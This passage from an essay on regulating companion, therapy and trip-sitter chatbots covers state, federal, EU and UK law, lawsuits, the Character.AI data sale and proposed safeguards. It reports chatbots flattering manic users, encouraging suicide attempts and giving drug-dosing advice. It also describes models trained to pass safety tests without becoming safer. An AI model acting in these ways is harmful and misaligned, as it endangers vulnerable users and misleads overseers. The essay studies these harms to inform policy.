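New York's companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (New York State Senate, 2025), has been in force since November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The provider must make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties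 of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year. That could close a small app, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could absorb it.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations, even if their makers designed them for something else. New York's law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt. That would be much harder to argue in California, which exempts only bots that people use solely for such work. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, also think California's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

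Operators in California can't offer a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and the protocol must include crisis referrals. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

In September 2026 California added a second law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. It requires companies that let children use companion chatbots to assess the risks before release and submit to independent audits. Eichen and Leong explain that when the danger of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company may either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026)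 describes a stricter duty, saying that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

Illinois regulates therapy instead of companionship. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' mental states. So an Illinois therapist probably couldn't give patients a chatbot like the one in the Romanian student study, or use one to look for signs of mania in a patient's journal. The act exempts peer support, but only from people who have experienced mental illness or recovery from drug use, so a chatbot doesn't qualify.

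| Law | Products covered | Duty in a crisis | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Chatbots designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs over time | Prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer the user to a crisis service | Injured users, by suing |
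| California, Adam's Law (most duties from July 2027) | The same chatbots, if children may use them | Notify a linked parent or give direct access to a crisis line | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents |
| Illinois AI therapy law | Therapy offered to the public through AI | None | State licensing department, up to $10,000 per violation |

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, nine of which take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to detect suicidal talk and refer the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a further step when the signs are severe or keep returning. Oregon's rule is the most useful of the three because it covers people who are still suicidal after seeing the crisis number. It requires the company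 to draw on clinical best practice to decide what the chatbot does next.

At least eight states now restrict AI therapy or chatbots that claim to provide it. Nevada bars companies from implying that a chatbot is a therapist or doctor. Utah allows mental health chatbots but bans their makers from selling what users type.

New York passed a second law in October 2026, effective January 1. It bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, including flattery and encouraging secrecy, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says several categories are vague, which could make them hard to enforce. The flattery ban is still the closest any of these laws comes to regulating sycophancy.

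Companies also help write these laws. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) found that companies were promoting safety rules that exempt some of their main products. The definitions in these laws deserve particular attention because a strict crisis rule doesn't protect users of an exempt product.

### Would any of these laws cover a bad trip?

Someone on LSD who writes "the walls are breathing and I can't get out" hasn't mentioned suicide or self-harm, so the legal duties New York and California impose for users in crisis probably don't apply. Tobey and colleagues note that several states' laws also include severe emotional crises. Those laws might cover a person panicking on mushrooms, because the cause of the crisis wouldn't matter. They would be less likely to cover Shah and Morrin's patient, who felt wonderful while he was becoming psychotic.

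Another gap is that the strictest new rules protect children, but Peter, Sam Nelson and the man in the London hospital were all adults. Adam's Law will protect adults only if a company chooses to apply it to everyone instead of checking ages.

The legal definitions don't fit custom sitter personas well. A sitter that someone uses for one night doesn't simulate a lasting relationship, so New York's law may not apply. California's law could cover The Shaman, the spirit guide that runs on ChatGPT, because ChatGPT itself can sustain a relationship. The duties would then fall on OpenAI, which makes the platform available, and probably not on the person who wrote the persona. In Illinois, a chatbot advertised as "integration therapy" would probably break the law, while one that offers "guidance" might not. Oregon licenses the people who supervise legal psilocybin sessions, but none of the chatbot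 rules described here requires anything similar of software that does part of their job.

### Federal, European and British rules

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and it can infer this from advertising. It generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone. A company that says its chatbot treats depression after a psilocybin session would probably need the agency's permission, while one that sells the same chatbot as a journal for "personal growth" might not. When FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices built on generative AI, the agency had not authorized any.

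The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. The FTC's powers over deception could also matter to drug users of any age, for instance if a company falsely promised that a human was monitoring their trip or that nobody would see the chat.

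The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit someone's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm, but only if the vulnerability comes from age, disability, or a social or economic situation. Bipolar disorder might count as a disability, but being on LSD for an evening almost certainly doesn't. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's decisions. This protects everyone, though a company could argue that its chatbot's flattery was an unintended side effect of training. European privacy law is more directly useful because it gives health data special protection and people a qualified right to have their data erased. EU medical device rules, like the FDA's, depend largely on what the maker says the product is for.

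Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom, which enforces it, said in 2024 that the Act can cover chatbots that users create and share with others. A published trip-sitter persona might therefore be covered when a private conversation with an ordinary chatbot isn't. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is illegal in Britain, but even the wider duties would miss much of the danger, because many harmful replies are legal, such as telling someone on mushrooms that they are enlightened.

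### Where do the lawsuits stand?

Courts have barely begun to decide who is responsible when a chatbot's replies contribute to a death. In the most important ruling so far, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots.

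The judge had to consider whether the app was a product, because a family can argue that a product's design was defective, as they could with a car. Character Technologies argued that the app was a service and that Garcia was complaining about words. The judge treated it as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the characters expressed. The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. At that early stage, the judge declined to hold that the output was speech, but let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it.

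The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed these rulings. Other judges may consider them but don't have to follow them.

Design and ideas would be hard to separate in a case about a drug. If ChatGPT's maker gave it no way to detect that a user hadn't slept for a week, that looks like a design problem. Telling a manic man that he has reached a level of enlightenment looks more like expressing an idea. But a lawyer could argue that the company's training rewarded agreement, which would make the flattery a design problem too.

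Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*), alleging defective design and a failure to warn. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Adam got around its safeguards. The case does not appear to have produced a verdict, or a ruling that settles whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech.

Plaintiffs keep filing new claims. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). In another case, parents say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive. They argue that this amounted to practising medicine without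 a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The same argument could matter in Nelson's case, since ChatGPT named a dose of Xanax for him. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws. All of these are allegations, and each plaintiff who claims an injury will have to show that the chatbot's replies helped cause it.

### Who else might get the chats?

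During a drug trip, a user may tell a chatbot about a crime they committed, their psychiatric history and the names of friends who were there. A therapist would have to keep most of this confidential. US health privacy law generally covers doctors, hospitals and insurers but not the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, so the user depends largely on the company's own privacy policy.

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell its assets. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the attorneys general, the data included chats with "therapist"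 and "physician" characters, linked to users' profiles, and risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026)). The sale could therefore include scores that the company created to protect users.

The states' main argument was that the company had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). They had earlier proposed nine conditions for protecting the data, but the company's draft sale contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The $10 million deal that a bidder called Smirks and Pangs signed in November depended on moving the chats without asking users for consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

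Bankruptcy law gives users some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal data, the court can approve a transfer only after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to review it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the Delaware court has ordered such a review. But an ombudsman can only advise, and the judge may still approve the sale.

On December 2, Character.ai announced that the same bidder had won the platform with an offer of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale includes the brand, website, apps and AI models, and the company says the service will continue under its new owner. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8 (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

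The company could ask each adult whether to transfer their chats to the new owner or delete them, and delete them if the person doesn't answer. Many users presumably want the service to continue with their characters and conversations intact, and deleting everything could distress people who depend on it. The new owner may also look after the data well. The buyer would probably pay less if users had this choice. The chats could be worth a great deal to someone blackmailing a user, but they can't be worth much per person to the buyer, whose winning bid comes to about $1.50 per American account for the whole platform, including its brand and models.

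### Which rules fit which products?

The risks differ enough between types of chatbot that a single set of rules would be too strict for some and too weak for others. Huge numbers of people in trouble use general-purpose chatbots, which weren't built for that purpose. A companion chatbot has more influence over each user, and selling a chatbot as a sitter encourages people to rely on it while they are impaired. The table shows how the main proposals could apply to each type.

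| Rule | General-purpose chatbot | Companion chatbot | Sitter or integration chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Simulated crises and drug states | The same, over weeks of simulated use | The same, then a supervised trial with people |
| Marketing and personas | No sitter personas in public directories unless they meet the sitter rules | No claims to be a therapist | No claim to replace a sober person |
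| Staffed escalation | Reviewers for imminent danger | Reviewers for imminent danger | A trained person on duty whenever the service is open |
| Incident reports | Deaths and serious injuries | The same, plus severe dependence | The same, plus every emergency call |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Yearly | Before launch and after major changes |
| Deletion | Simple deletion of any chat | The same, including saved memories | Automatic, unless the user keeps the chat |
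| Closure or withdrawal | Notice before removing a model | Notice, export and a choice about transfer | The same, plus referral to human support |

### Tests and audits

Requiring tests is the most valuable of these rules, because testing can catch a failure before anyone gets hurt. Testing is also fairly cheap for a large company, since even Transluce, a nonprofit, has done it on a large scale. If 3,000 test conversations produced no dangerous reply, the rule of thumb used earlier for trial data would suggest a true rate below about 1 in 1,000. That could still mean up to 1,200 dangerous conversations a week if each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent had one conversation, so a large company should test far more than 3,000.

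A company can train its model to pass outside testers' safety tests without making it safer. The model might produce long replies that satisfy a checklist but are useless to someone on LSD. Testers should therefore keep some of their scenarios secret and change them regularly.

An independent audit would make it harder for a company to hide bad results. Under Adam's Law, the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. Earlier versions of the bill would have sent every audit report to the attorney general, who would have published a yearly summary, according to the official digests reproduced by CalMatters (2026). The final law lets the attorney general request a report only for cause and keeps it confidential. Parents and researchers will therefore learn little from the audits unless companies choose to publish them. Companies can fairly object that publishing full reports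 would help people get around the safeguards. A public summary with failure rates would avoid most of that problem.

The cost of audits could also drive small developers, including harm reduction charities, out of the market. Regulators could charge them less or provide a standard test, but shouldn't exempt a small trip-sitting app entirely, since its users may be in more danger than ChatGPT's.

### Marketing and personas

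Restricting what companies claim would cost them little beyond lost sales. A trip-sitting app shouldn't call itself safe to use alone, and a chatbot persona shouldn't claim to have taken drugs. Platforms can enforce these rules by searching their public directories for terms such as "trip sitter" and having a person check the results.

An advertising ban would have a limited effect, because anyone can write a private persona in a minute. No advertising rule would have stopped Sophie Rottenberg from creating the persona "Harry", so the underlying model has to behave safely in any role. A ban could also lead honest harm reduction services to use vague language about "wellness", leaving users less sure what they are getting. The rule should therefore allow plain descriptions, such as "helps you stay calm until a friend arrives".

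### Staff and incident reports

Human staff are the most expensive safeguard. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, even if almost nobody needs help. If a small sitter app had 3,000 sessions a month and its users needed escalation as rarely as Fireside's callers, about 1 in 300, it would escalate only ten sessions a month. Its owner might reasonably object to paying four people for that. Several apps could share a service such as Fireside's, or an app could close its sitter at hours when no staff are available. Closing it would leave some people alone, but they would know that before taking the drug.

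The main drawback of reviewing conversations with general-purpose chatbots is the loss of privacy, since reviewers have to read very personal messages. Companies should review conversations only when someone's life appears to be in danger, and should tell users in advance that this may happen.

California's yearly count of crisis referrals is a start on incident reporting, but the number is easy to misread because a company that reduces false alarms can appear to be helping fewer people. In the earlier example, a detector with 99% specificity flagged about 11,300 people per million users. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut that to about 2,300, while still flagging everyone in crisis whom the first detector caught.

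Companies should also report serious outcomes they learn about, such as deaths, hospital stays and police visits, and how they learned of them. A pattern across several companies could reveal a danger that none of them would notice alone. Companies rarely find out what happened after a chat, and a death soon after a conversation doesn't prove the conversation caused it. Early reports in aviation and medicine have the same problem. A regulator can treat reports as leads to investigate, not as admissions of fault. But if reports lead straight to lawsuits, companies may try not to learn about harm.

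### Deletion, closure and withdrawn models

A sitter chatbot could delete each conversation after, say, 30 days unless the user saves it. This would protect people from a later sale, leak or police request, and little would be lost except training data. But chat logs are the best evidence when something goes wrong. Shah and Morrin could describe their patient's case in detail because they had the transcript, and Rottenberg's parents learned what had happened from her chats. Users should be able to download a conversation before it disappears, and companies should keep the records of a reported serious incident under restricted access. Companies also can't guarantee deletion. In 2025 a court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

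Adam's Law will require companies to turn off chatbots' persistent memory for children by default. This should reduce children's attachment to chatbots and keep old delusions from returning in new conversations. But it could also make a chatbot forget a useful warning sign, such as an earlier question about lithium.

When a service closes, its owner should give users notice, a copy of their chats and a choice about any transfer. A bankrupt company may have no money left to do this properly, so regulators could require companies that run companion chatbots to set aside funds while they are still solvent. Start-ups would object to tying up cash they need to grow, but the sum could be small, since exporting and deleting data costs much less than running the service.

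Withdrawing a model can hurt people too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after many complained. A few weeks' notice would let attached users prepare and would be little burden to the company. But GPT-4o was the model that encouraged Shah and Morrin's patient. A company should withdraw a dangerous model at once and, on the same day, give users an explanation and a way to reach a person.
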